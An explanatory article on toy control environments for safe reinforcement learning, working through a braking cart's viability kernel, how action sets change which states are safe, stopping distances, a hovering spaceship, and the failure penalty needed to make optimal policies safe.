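# Toy control environments for comparing the safety of reinforcement learning policies near failure

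## What a toy control environment contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At every step the program chooses an action, its world changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Nobody shows it the right action. Over many attempts it adjusts how it chooses actions to collect more total reward. Researchers often run this training in simulation, because a real robot that crashes while learning is slow to reset and expensive to repair. They call the simulated world and its rules an environment.

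A toy control environment is a system simple enough to be described completely by a few numbers and steered with a few commands. The *state* is the value of those numbers at one moment, for example the system's speed and its distance from an obstacle. An *actuator* is the part of the system that takes commands, such as a brake, motor or thruster, and the *action set* lists every available command. Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. The designer chooses this set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) uses states after which someone would have to reset or replace the machine.

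Training usually aims to maximize the discounted sum of a policy's rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its original size when γ = 0.99, but a reward only ten steps away counts for less than 1% when γ = 0.6. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum from that state onwards, and many learning algorithms work by estimating it.

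*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library in which an environment consists of five functions. They produce the starting state, compute what the policy observes, compute the next state from the current state and action, compute the reward, and determine whether the run, or *episode*, has ended. The library includes small systems such as a pole balancing on a cart and a lunar lander.

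### The braking cart

One example is a cart rolling along a straight track towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance to the wall, d, and its speed, v. The distance is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the speed is a whole number from 0 to 4, so there are 50 possible states. The cart has one actuator, which changes its speed by an amount a. The standard actions are −1 (brake), 0 (coast) and +1 (accelerate).

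1. The new speed is v' = v + a, except that speed never drops below 0 or rises above 4.
2. The new distance is d' = d − v'.
3. If d' is 0 or less, the cart has hit the wall and failed.

Each step lasts one control interval, the time the cart holds an action before the policy can choose another. The cart cannot reverse, so it can never regain lost distance.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies almost the same system in real units. A vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle, can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, and picks a new action every tenth of a second. This small problem is worth studying because the vehicle earns more reward the less it brakes, but hits the obstacle if it brakes too late.

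### States that have not failed but are already lost

A cart at distance d = 3 from the wall with speed v = 3 has not failed, but every sequence of actions from there ends in a crash. If the cart accelerates, its speed becomes 4 and its distance −1. If it coasts, its distance becomes 0. If it brakes, its speed falls to 2 and its distance to 1, so it survives the step. But from (d = 1, v = 2), even braking gives speed 1 and distance 0. The policy's actions only affect whether the cart crashes on this step or the next.

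The terms used here come from viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within given limits. A state is *viable* if some sequence of actions from it avoids the failure set forever. A state is *unviable* if it has not failed but every sequence of actions from it ends in failure. The *viability kernel* is the set of all viable states, and a *viable action* is one that leads from a viable state to another viable state. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that the kernel is the largest safe set and that a system that leaves it fails within a finite time. The cart fails at most three steps after leaving it.

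The fatal mistake therefore comes before the crash, sometimes well before it. Suppose the cart is at (d=6, v=3) and coasts. It reaches (3, 3) without crashing, then hits the wall two steps later. The last action before the crash is taken at (1, 2), where no action could have prevented it. The mistake was coasting at (6, 3), and a learner that assigns blame only to the action immediately before a crash will miss it.

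Heim and colleagues built an even smaller example, a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. It has five states, numbered from the top down, and state 5 is the crash. The ship can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable. In state 4, the ship has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. In state 3, exactly one action saves the ship, and that action only holds it in place, so the ship can stay up forever but never climb back.

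Names vary between research communities. Yang and colleagues would call the kernel the maximum endlessly feasible region. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe" for every state outside the failure set, so the cart at (3, 3) would be both safe and unviable.

### Computing the viability kernel

Finding the kernel does not require trying every sequence of actions. A short procedure does it:

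1. Start with all states that have not failed.
2. Delete every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

For the cart, the first pass deletes the six states where the cart hits the wall immediately even if it brakes: (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 4), with distance written first. The second pass deletes (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 4), because braking from each leads to a state deleted in the first pass. The third deletes (6, 4), because braking from it leads to (3, 3). The fourth deletes nothing, so 40 states remain.

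Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the procedure as K₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ), where Pre(K) is the set of states from which some action leads into K. After k passes, the set Kₖ contains exactly the states from which the system can stay out of failure for the next k steps. Wang and Zhang prove that these sets converge to the viability kernel under mild conditions that also cover systems with continuous states. On a finite grid, the procedure stops after finitely many passes, as *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) also notes, because each pass either removes a state or ends the procedure.

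A formula also gives the cart's viable states. Lower speed and more distance never make the cart less safe, so if any sequence of actions can save it, full braking can. Under full braking from speed v, the cart covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 units before it stops. It survives if at least one unit of track is left, so a state is viable when d > v(v−1)/2.

| Speed v | Distance covered under full braking | Viable distances | Viable states |
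|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 to 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 to 10 | 4 |

The formula and the procedure give the same result for all 40 states. Yang and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for their vehicle, which can stop in time when its distance in metres is at least v²/20, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, it needs 5 metres.

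Small details of the rules can affect how many states are viable. If the cart moved at its old speed first and changed speed afterwards, it would need v(v+1)/2 units to stop, and only 30 of the 50 states would be viable, even with the same wall, actions and grid. Gymnasium's convention is to give an environment a new version number whenever a change alters its behaviour.

In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) run the deletion procedure on state-action pairs, using an 800 by 800 grid for a simple model of a running leg. This yields the viable actions as well as the viable states. The cart has 120 state-action pairs across its 40 viable states, and 90 of those pairs are viable. In ten of the states, the only viable action is to brake. No viable action leads to speed 4, since accelerating from (10, 3) lands the cart in (6, 4), which is not viable. A cart in a viable state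 can therefore have speed 4 only at the start of an episode. Heim and Spröwitz also point out that a policy must choose only viable actions to avoid failure forever from every viable state.

The kernel depends on how the system moves, the action set and the failure set, but not on the reward. The cart therefore has the same 40 viable states whatever reward a policy is trained on.

How far ahead a controller plans affects its safety. Yang and colleagues tested controllers that plan a fixed number of steps, carry out the first, and plan again. With a short horizon, these controllers crashed from states where full braking would have prevented a crash, because the crash lay beyond the steps they planned until it was too late to avoid. With a horizon of ten steps, they survived from almost all the states where survival was possible.

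### The builder's other choices

The rules of motion and the failure set determine which states are viable, at least when nothing is random or hidden. The builder must also choose when episodes end, where they start, what the policy observes and whether anything is random. According to *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), researchers agree that such choices affect training, but the choices remain underexplored.

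Episodes usually end at a failure. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that this speeds up learning because episodes are shorter, there are fewer behaviours to search through, and an ideal policy never needs to know what to do after a violation. *CaT* (2024), which studies legged robots, objects that a learner whose episode stops at every violation learns nothing about how to recover from one. It proposes ending the episode with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. The objection matters little for the cart, which can't recover from hitting a wall, but it matters more when a robot can exceed a limit and then return within it.

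Termination can also distort a learner's value estimates. Algorithms generally set the value after a terminal state to zero. If the cart loses a point at every step, a crash that ends the episode also stops the losses, so crashing early can appear better than continuing. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies a subtler problem in one family of goal-reaching methods. These methods learn from the relative frequency of the future states they have recorded, and they systematically overestimate the chance of reaching the goal because they leave out the probability lost to failure.

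Builders need to distinguish running out of time from failing. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing game that stops after a fixed number of laps. If the finish line counts as a true ending, a driver who would have crashed just beyond it is not penalized. If it counts as a cut-off, the driver learns to behave as though the race continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends the second treatment for policies that must work beyond the time limit. At a time-out, the algorithm should keep using its estimate of the final state's value instead of zero. Time-outs can also make crash counts too low, because an episode that times out with the cart at (3, 3) records no failure, although one was certain.

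Starting states affect both what a policy learns and how safe it appears. If each episode starts in one of the 50 states at random, even the best possible policy crashes in 20% of episodes, because ten of the states are unviable. According to *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a policy also gets worse if the algorithm keeps optimising it on starts from which every policy fails. If every episode instead starts with the cart parked at distance 10, the cart can visit only 30 of the 50 states without failing, and it never reaches speed 4 before hitting the wall. A policy trained this way may be flawless from its usual start but have learned nothing about the rest of the grid.

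Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured this effect on simulated walking machines. A two-legged walker trained from starting positions close to one standard pose earned an average reward of 2,459 when tested from that pose, but only about 10 when the test drew its starting joint angles from their full range. Walkers trained on the full range earned 585 in that second test, so broad training made policies more robust but greatly reduced their peak performance. The effect did not hold for a simulated running cheetah, where the narrowly trained policy scored slightly better on the broad test than the broadly trained one (2,118 against 2,002).

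In a simulator, the builder can also influence which states the learner visits. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) assumes a simulator that can begin an episode in any chosen state, and it tests robustness from a separate set of start states. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studies a learner that the environment returns to the start at random times during training. These resets affect learning only by changing which states the learner visits.

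The policy may observe less than the full state. If the cart's policy sees only the distance and has no memory, it must choose the same action at (4, 3) and (4, 0). The only viable action at (4, 3) is to brake, so a policy that brakes there also brakes at (4, 0). A cart that comes to rest at distance 4 will therefore stay there forever, which is safe but not useful. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) treats the general problem by dividing the state variables into observable and latent ones. One of its examples is a robot whose altitude sensor has a bias of plus or minus one. Some omissions are harmless, at least for reward. When Reda and colleagues removed the ground-contact signals from four simulated walkers, only the walker with the most contact points earned a lower reward.

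Finally, the dynamics may be deterministic, as the cart's are, or partly random. Randomness changes what "viable" can mean. If the actuator slips one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged whatever the command, no moving cart is certain to stop. If a state is viable only when failure can be avoided with certainty, as in Wang and Zhang's definition, the kernel shrinks from 40 states to the ten in which the cart is already parked. Excluding (10, 1) is hard to justify, because a cart there would crash under steady braking only after ten slips in a row, a chance of one in ten billion. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similarly strict standard, in which the policy must avoid failure whatever an adversarial disturbance does. Eisele and colleagues instead call a state viable if some policy avoids failure with a probability of at least 1 − δ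 over a fixed number of steps. They limit the number of steps because the noise in their systems is unbounded, so safety can't be guaranteed forever. If a 5% risk of crashing is acceptable, 30 of the slipping cart's states are viable.

### Why small size matters

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a set of benchmark systems for comparing safe controllers. They repeat the old advice that a benchmark should be complex enough to expose the problems in a design and simple enough for people to understand the comparison. One of their systems, a drone that moves only up and down, has two state variables, height and vertical speed.

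For questions about failure, the stronger argument for small systems is that someone can compute exactly which states and choices are viable. Anyone can list the cart's 40 viable states and 90 viable choices on paper and check a learned policy against them. Massiani and colleagues did the equivalent by brute force for a simulated satellite on a grid of 401 by 301 states. But the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Yuan and colleagues' drone that moves in a vertical plane has six, so a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion states. Heim and colleagues published code that computes the true viable sets for their examples, but warn that it is practical only for small systems.

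The cart's kernel is exact because the cart moves on a grid. For a continuous system such as a satellite or a vehicle, the grid is an approximation, so the computed kernel can differ from the true one. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), Patrick Saint-Pierre's classic grid algorithm generally includes some points that do not belong in the kernel, though their share falls as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that, at any finite resolution, the computed set may not consistently overestimate or underestimate the true set, and can label unsafe states as safe. A builder who wants a firm reference for such a system has to check that the boundary does not move when the grid gets finer.

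Researchers disagree about how to keep a policy from failing. Some favor subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy fails, so that it learns to avoid failure. Others think the designer should compute or estimate the viability kernel and allow only actions that keep the system inside it. A third group would let the policy propose any action and add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and changes any it classifies as unsafe.

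## How the available actions change which states are safe

The braking cart's 40 viable states depend on its brake and motor. Changing the action set can change the kernel even if the wall, the grid and the rules of motion stay fixed. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* compares several ways of steering the same system, so it includes the set of available controls, U, in its symbol for the kernel, Viab<sub>U</sub>.

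### The cart with different actuators

The table gives the results for five action sets. The third column shows how many of the actions available in viable states are viable. The last column shows the number of states from which no sequence of actions leads to a crash.

| Action set | Viable states (of 50) | Viable state-action pairs | States from which no policy can crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, +1} | 10 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
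| {−1, 0} | 40 | 70 of 80 | 10 |
| {−1, 0, +1} | 40 | 90 of 120 | 0 |
| {−2, −1, 0, +1} | 47 | 158 of 188 | 0 |
| {−1, 0, +1, +2} | 40 | 101 of 160 | 0 |

With {0, +1} the cart has no brake and will hit the wall once it moves, so only the ten parked states are viable. The ordinary brake, −1, raises the total to 40. A stronger brake, −2, raises it to 47, because the cart stops at once from speed 2, after one unit from speed 3, and after two units from speed 4.

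A cart at (3, 3) is unviable with the weak brake alone, but the strong brake can stop it. The first step of strong braking reduces its speed to 1 and its distance to 2, and the second stops it. The cart can also use the weak brake on the first step, because the strong brake can still stop it from (1, 2).

Strengthening the brake further adds fewer viable states. A brake of −3 makes 49 of the 50 states viable, and a brake of −4, which stops the cart immediately from any speed, makes all 50 viable.

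The strong brake makes seven more states viable, but if it fails while the cart is in one of them, the cart will crash whatever it does next. Having the strong brake may also lead a policy to drive faster. For example, a policy trained with it can learn to accelerate from (10, 3) to (6, 4), which is fatal with the standard actions but viable with −2 available.

### Why adding actions never shrinks the kernel

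If an action set B contains every action in a smaller set A, the kernel for B contains the kernel for A. By definition, from any state in the kernel for A, some endless sequence of actions from A keeps the system out of the failure set. Those actions are also in B and have the same effects there, so the same sequence works under B and the state is in the kernel for B.

The proof applies only when a builder adds actions without removing old ones or changing their effects. A stronger brake that makes the cart heavier changes what the motor does, so the kernel could shrink. If the builder replaces one brake with another, neither action set contains the other, and comparing the kernels requires computing both.

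Roboticists know the same result in terms of unsafe states. *Inevitable collision states* introduced that name for states from which a robot will collide with a fixed or moving obstacle whatever it does. *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle* (Parthasarathi and Fraichard, 2007) expresses the set of these states as an intersection. Each possible sequence of future commands has a set of states from which it leads to a collision, and a state is an inevitable collision state if it belongs to all of these sets. Considering fewer sequences means intersecting fewer sets, so the resulting set can only stay the same or grow.

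This property makes a practical safety check possible. No program can test infinitely many futures, but a program that tests only a few will never accept a doomed state. It may reject some safe states, and Parthasarathi and Fraichard warn that a poor selection of futures may reject most of them. On the cart, a program that tests only steady coasting would accept just the ten parked states, while one that tests only full braking would accept all 40 viable states.

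Braking is the right manoeuvre to test because the wall stands still. Parthasarathi and Fraichard note that a moving object can still hit a car that has stopped safely. They therefore also test, for each moving object, a manoeuvre that matches the car's velocity to the object's, since two objects with the same velocity never collide unless they are already touching. Some systems have no safe manoeuvre of either kind. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a small aircraft that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. Once inside, the aircraft may be unable to avoid a collision. In that case the whole cave is unviable, and so is every state from which the aircraft can't avoid entering it.

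### Why more actions can still mean more crashes

The proof concerns the best available sequence of actions, which a policy may not choose. Early in training, a policy often acts almost at random. With the standard set, a cart at (2, 1) that picks each action with equal probability has a 1/3 chance of leaving the kernel, because braking and coasting are viable but accelerating hits the wall. Adding the action −2 makes three of the four actions viable and lowers the chance to 1/4. Adding +2 instead means that two of the four actions hit the wall, which raises the chance to 1/2.

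The same pattern holds across the grid. With the standard action set, a random action in a random viable state takes the cart out of the kernel 25% of the time. Adding −2 to the set lowers this to 16%, and adding +2 raises it to 37%. Adding +2 makes no new state viable, because going faster never helps the cart avoid the wall. It adds 11 viable state-action pairs and 29 unviable ones.

Adding actions can enlarge the kernel, but the set of states that no policy can crash from (the last column of the table) can only shrink or stay the same, because every sequence that led to a crash is still available. The cart has such states only under {−1, 0}. With those two actions a parked cart can't move, so even a random policy keeps it safe forever, but it can't do any task that requires movement. If every episode starts with the cart parked, {−1, 0} produces no crashes, and a comparison that counts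 only crashes would rank it above the standard set.

### Stopping distance when speed is continuous

On a real track, speed and distance vary continuously. Let A be the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. A cart moving at speed v needs v/A seconds to stop and travels at an average speed of v/2 while it does so. The stopping distance is therefore

v/A × v/2 = v²/(2A).

A cart moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop if its braking deceleration A is 1 metre per second squared, and 4 metres if A is 0.5. Halving A doubles the stopping distance, and doubling the speed quadruples it. The formula Yang and colleagues use for their vehicle, v²/20, is the case A = 10.

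LaValle derives the same result for a particle of unit mass under a force between −1 and 1. The doomed region in front of the obstacle widens with the square of the particle's speed, while the obstacle itself stays the same size. The region grows only on the side from which the particle approaches, because a particle moving away from the obstacle is safe at any speed.

The grid cart needs slightly less room, v(v−1)/2 instead of v²/2 when A = 1.

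If the cart keeps its speed for τ seconds before the brakes act, it travels an extra vτ metres, so its stopping distance is vτ + v²/(2A). At 2 metres per second with A = 1, a delay of half a second raises this distance from 2 metres to 3. The control interval can cause such a delay, because a policy that has just chosen to coast cannot brake until the interval ends. If the cart instead accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during that half-second, it travels 1.125 metres and reaches 2.5 metres per second, then needs another 3.125 metres to stop, for a total of 4.25 metres.

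Brakes may also need time to reach full strength. A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, makes the deceleration build up gradually. If the deceleration rises steadily from zero to A over T seconds, the stopping distance is v²/(2A) + vT/2 − AT²/24, provided the cart is still moving when the brakes reach full strength. With v = 2, A = 1 and T = 1, this is about 2.96 metres. The gradual build-up adds roughly half as much distance as a delay of the same length with no braking.

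In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect learned driving policies. They trained the same learning algorithm for 2 billion steps under different action limits in a traffic simulator built from recorded road scenes. The unconstrained version let a car switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. Two restricted versions limited acceleration and jerk, one to the extremes of observed human driving and the other to what seated passengers find comfortable.

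| Limits on the actions | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| Passenger comfort | 92.73% | 2.27% |

The restricted rows use a method that spreads the available commands evenly over the range the limits allow at each moment. A simpler method kept a fixed list of commands and cut off any that exceeded the limits. The first method reached more goals under both sets of limits, but the simpler one had slightly fewer collisions under the comfort limits (2.12% against 2.27%).

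The direction of these results fits the proof, since fewer actions leave fewer ways to avoid a collision. But the results come from trained policies rather than kernels, so part of the difference may come from learning. A policy that controlled jerk without realistic comfort limits also had a higher collision rate than the unconstrained version, at 1.16%. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of jerk control to the less direct effect of each action. Jerk changes acceleration, which changes speed, which changes position, so a single action barely moves the car and the learner has trouble telling which action helped.

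They also dispute that the unconstrained policies are safer in any useful sense. Those policies avoided collisions through sudden braking and steering that no passenger would accept, and exceeded even the looser limits on more than a quarter of their steps. They attribute the low collision rate to what the simulator permits rather than to good driving. They say the looser limits reduced performance only slightly, which is fair for goals reached, but collisions more than tripled. In a toy environment, too, a kernel is only as realistic as its action set. If a builder gives the cart a brake that no real cart has, the kernel will include states from which a real cart would crash.

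### Commanding speed or commanding force

In every version of the cart so far, the policy commands a change in speed, which is close to commanding a force. If the policy could instead choose the next speed directly, as any whole number from 0 to 4, it could stop immediately in any state by choosing 0, so all 50 states would be viable. The current speed would no longer matter, so distance alone would describe the cart's state.

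LaValle points out that the doomed region is just the obstacle itself for driftless systems, which stay where they are when the command is zero. A vehicle with momentum can be doomed before it reaches the obstacle, as in LaValle's example of one travelling at 100 kilometres per hour two metres from a wall. Even if it braked at 10 metres per second squared, it would need about 39 metres to stop.

Direct control of speed enlarges the kernel but can make a random policy more likely to crash. At (2, 1), the cart survives if the policy picks a next speed of 0 or 1 and hits the wall if it picks 2, 3 or 4. The probability of crashing on that step is therefore 3/5, compared with 1/3 under the standard actions.

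Real motors can't set a speed instantly. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the widely used simulator MuJoCo handles a velocity command. An actuator model multiplies the difference between the commanded and current velocity by a constant to get a torque, or turning force. The simulator then calculates the resulting acceleration, and from it the new velocity and position.

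With the same arrangement on the continuous cart, the policy commands a velocity, but the motor's force limit still determines which states are viable. Suppose the policy commands a speed of zero while the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, and the controller's target deceleration is twice the current speed. With an unlimited motor, the cart would brake more gently as it slowed and travel 1 metre before stopping. If the motor can produce at most 1 metre per second squared, the cart brakes at that limit until its speed falls to 0.5 metres per second, which takes 1.875 metres. It travels another 0.25 metres before stopping, for a total of 2.125 metres, slightly more than the 2 metres it would need under full braking.

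Azimi and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm with four kinds of command and tested them on a real arm. Two kinds specified joint movements, as velocities or as small changes of position. The other two specified hand movements in the same two ways, and software converted these into joint movements. In simulation, policies using each kind of command learned to pick up a block in at least 98% of attempts. On the real arm, with 12 trials for each kind, the policies using joint commands succeeded every time, while those using hand position changes succeeded in 42% of trials and those using hand velocities in none. They suggest that small differences between the simulated and real arm distort the conversion from hand to joint movements.

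No kind of command was best on every measure of safety. When the arm picked up the block, joint velocity commands produced less jerk than joint position changes (16 against 53 metres per second cubed). When it pushed the block, joint velocity commands moved the block furthest but caused a median of eight collisions per trial, against none for joint position changes. The collision counts varied widely over only ten trials, and the position commands also went through a controller that Azimi and colleagues had tuned to be less stiff, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the command type.

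### The hovering spaceship

A system can have unviable states even when it has no momentum. Heim and colleagues turned their five-state spaceship into a continuous version with one state variable, s, which increases towards the ground at s = 2. The craft moves according to

ds/dt = 0.1 + tanh(0.75s) − a,

where a is the thrust, from 0 up to some maximum. The tanh function rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as s increases from zero, so the downward pull is stronger near the ground. Thrust acts directly on the craft's speed, and the craft has no momentum to overcome. It is still not driftless, because it falls when the thrust is zero.

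The craft can hold its position if its maximum thrust is at least 0.1 + tanh(0.75s). Solving for s gives the lowest point at which it can hover:

s = artanh(maximum thrust − 0.1) / 0.75,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Heim and colleagues set the maximum thrust to 0.5, which gives s ≈ 0.565. Anywhere above that point, full thrust lifts the craft, and anywhere below it the craft sinks whatever it does. Only 28% of the range between s = 0 and the ground is viable. A maximum thrust of 0.8 moves the limit to about 1.156 and makes 58% of the range viable. At the ground the pull is 0.1 + tanh(1.5) ≈ 1.005, so a maximum thrust of about 1.005 makes every state above the ground viable, and any extra thrust adds no more.

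Failure can come long after the craft has become unviable. From s = 0.6, just below the limit, a craft with maximum thrust 0.5 sinks at first at only about 0.02 units per second under full thrust. It would crash in less than two seconds in free fall, but full thrust delays the crash to almost seven seconds, so a five-second test would record no failure.

The craft can choose a new thrust only once per second. This leaves the kernel unchanged, because a craft at or above the limit can hold full thrust, but it changes which actions are viable. If a craft at s = 0.4 cuts its engine, it crosses the limit after about 0.37 seconds, before it can restart the engine, so the action is fatal. If it could choose a new thrust every tenth of a second, it could fall for three intervals and then recover. Heim and colleagues chose the gravity and control interval to make unviable behaviour common, because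 they wanted a hard test for a method that learns the safe set from samples.

Robot arms have a similar strength threshold. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) proves that if an arm's motors can hold it still against gravity in every position, then an arm that is viable in some position at some velocity is also viable there at any lower speed in the same direction. This is because the arm can follow the same safe path more slowly. The torque this requires lies between the torque of the original movement and the torque needed to hold the arm still, both of which are within the motors' limits.

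The assumption is necessary because an arm too weak to hold itself out horizontally might still be moving fast enough to swing up to a position where it can rest. For such an arm, slowing down can turn a viable state into an unviable one, which never happens with the braking cart.

### Comparing bodies before choosing a policy

The kernel doesn't depend on the policy, so a designer can compare machines before training a policy for them. Heim and Spröwitz did this for two simple models of a running leg. One leg is a straight spring, and the other has two segments joined at a knee with a spring in the joint, so its stiffness changes as it bends. Both models have a mass of 80 kilograms and the same total energy. The state is the height at the top of each hop, expressed as a share of that energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. The runner fails if its body hits the ground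 or it reverses direction.

The two legs have the same viability kernel, or set of viable states, but the jointed leg has 36% more viable state-action pairs. To find how much error in the landing angle each leg could tolerate, Heim and Spröwitz repeated the deletion procedure, removing every action that could lead to failure if the actual angle differed from the chosen one by up to a fixed amount. The straight leg had no safe choices left once the error exceeded 10.75 degrees either way, while the jointed leg still had some up to 20 degrees. These limits apply to the best possible policy for each leg, so a badly chosen policy could fail with much smaller errors.

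Earlier studies of legs that land at a fixed angle found that a jointed leg was more stable only at low speeds. Heim and Spröwitz allowed the angle to change with every hop. The number of states from which the jointed leg could recover still fell at high speeds, but less severely than in the earlier studies.

They then used the size of the viable set as a design target for a simulated one-legged robot whose hip and knee motors imitated springs. An optimization program adjusted four stiffness values to make as many state-action pairs viable as possible, which took about three and a half hours on a 28-core computer. The viable share of all state-action pairs rose from 0.08 to 0.23, while the set of viable states hardly changed. The robot's "body" was partly software, since a low-level controller produced the springs, but for a policy that chooses only the landing angle and the amount of thrust,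 real and imitated springs are both part of the machine.

Comparing the sizes of viable sets is fair only if the action sets match. Both running legs have the same range of landing angles, and the robot's range stayed the same throughout the optimization. On the cart, adding the action +2 raises the number of viable state-action pairs from 90 to 101, but it makes random actions more dangerous because it adds more unviable pairs than viable ones.

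A simple count also gives every state equal weight, even those a machine may rarely or never visit. The standard cart's count, for example, includes the four viable states at speed 4, which can occur only at the start of an episode. *Softness is something you also need! Why compliance helps control* (2026) raises this issue for an unpowered walking machine with a springy ankle. It finds that the body affects both which states are viable and how likely the machine is to reach each one, and recommends describing a design by both.

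More recent work casts some doubt on how much such scores predict. *Beyond Task Reward* (2026) scored 874 simulated bodies by how well they still performed when their controllers were restricted, a measure that differs from the size of the viable set but serves a similar purpose. Two bodies whose task rewards differed by only 0.2% differed by a factor of 2.8 on this score. But bodies selected for a high score were no better than bodies selected for reward at tolerating noisy actions, delayed commands or failing actuators. Heim and Spröwitz's tolerance of 20 degrees doesn't face the same objection, because they computed it directly from the model. It does depend on the model being right, and they left errors in the model to future work.

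## The view that failure should carry a price

On this view, the learner's score should drop whenever the system fails, so that a policy that fails often scores badly. The designer only has to supply a signal that marks each failure, and training then pushes the policy toward failing less often.

Penalizing failure requires very little of the designer, because the learner needs no model of how the system moves. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) trained a controller for a feed tank in a chemical plant whose inflows varied at random. The controller learned from simulated episodes and did not need the linear equations or normally distributed inflows that an earlier method for the same tank relied on.

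A penalty for failure also works with ordinary learning algorithms, because it changes only the quantity they maximize. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any standard algorithm can be used. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two popular ones, PPO and SAC, need only small changes to their code.

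The learner also learns the task and the safety requirement together, so it can find out which fast manoeuvres are survivable instead of avoiding everything near the wall. A crash penalty also stays easy to write down as systems grow. It is a single number even for the six-variable drone of Yuan and colleagues, where a grid over all six variables would be far too large to compute.

The price of failure is either a *penalty*, an amount subtracted from the reward when the system fails, or a *cost budget*, an upper limit on the expected total of a separate safety cost.

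### A penalty on the braking cart

Suppose the cart has the standard actions and starts at (2, 1). Its reward at each step equals its new speed, and the discount factor is 0.9. A crash ends the episode and subtracts p points from that step's reward.

The best safe plan is to coast to (1, 1), which earns 1, and then brake and stay parked. It returns 1. The best crashing plan also begins by coasting, but then accelerates into the wall. It earns 1 on the first step and 2 − p on the second, so its return is

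1 + 0.9 × (2 − p) = 2.8 − 0.9p.

Crashing therefore gives a higher return than not crashing as long as the penalty p is below 2. The optimal policy crashes in every episode when p is 1.9 and never crashes when p is 2.1.

Other starting states need larger penalties. From (9, 3), the best safe plan returns about 7.15. A cart that instead drives at the wall at speed 4 crashes on the third step and returns 10.84 − 0.81p, so the penalty p must exceed about 4.56. No other viable state needs more than that, so any penalty above this threshold makes the optimal policy safe from all 40 viable states. If the designer doubles the reward for speed, the threshold doubles too.

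### Why a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that a sufficient penalty exists for a broad class of systems. Their theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that every unviable state leads to failure within the same fixed number of steps. A finite grid always meets the last condition because the system can't visit an unviable state twice. If it did, it could repeat the loop forever and avoid failure, so the state would not be unviable.

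Under these conditions, there is a finite failure penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

Penalties far above the threshold do no harm in theory, because a policy that never fails never incurs them. Raising the penalty lowers the return of plans that end in failure and leaves the ranking of the safe plans unchanged. The best safe return from (2, 1) is 1 whether the penalty is 3 or 3 million.

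The size of the threshold comes from comparing the best outcome of leaving the kernel with the worst outcome of staying. A policy that leaves earns at most R_out on the way out. From then until failure it earns at most R_U per step, and the penalty arrives up to T steps later, when it counts for only γᵀp. A policy that stays earns at least R_in on the same step and at least V_min, the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy, from the next step on. Leaving is never worthwhile if p is greater than

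[R_U × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ.

Suppose the reward is 1 for leaving the kernel or being outside it, and 0 for staying inside. The table gives the resulting bound for several discount factors.

| Failure can take up to | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 steps | 688 | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 steps | about 114,000 | 82.4 | 24.5 |

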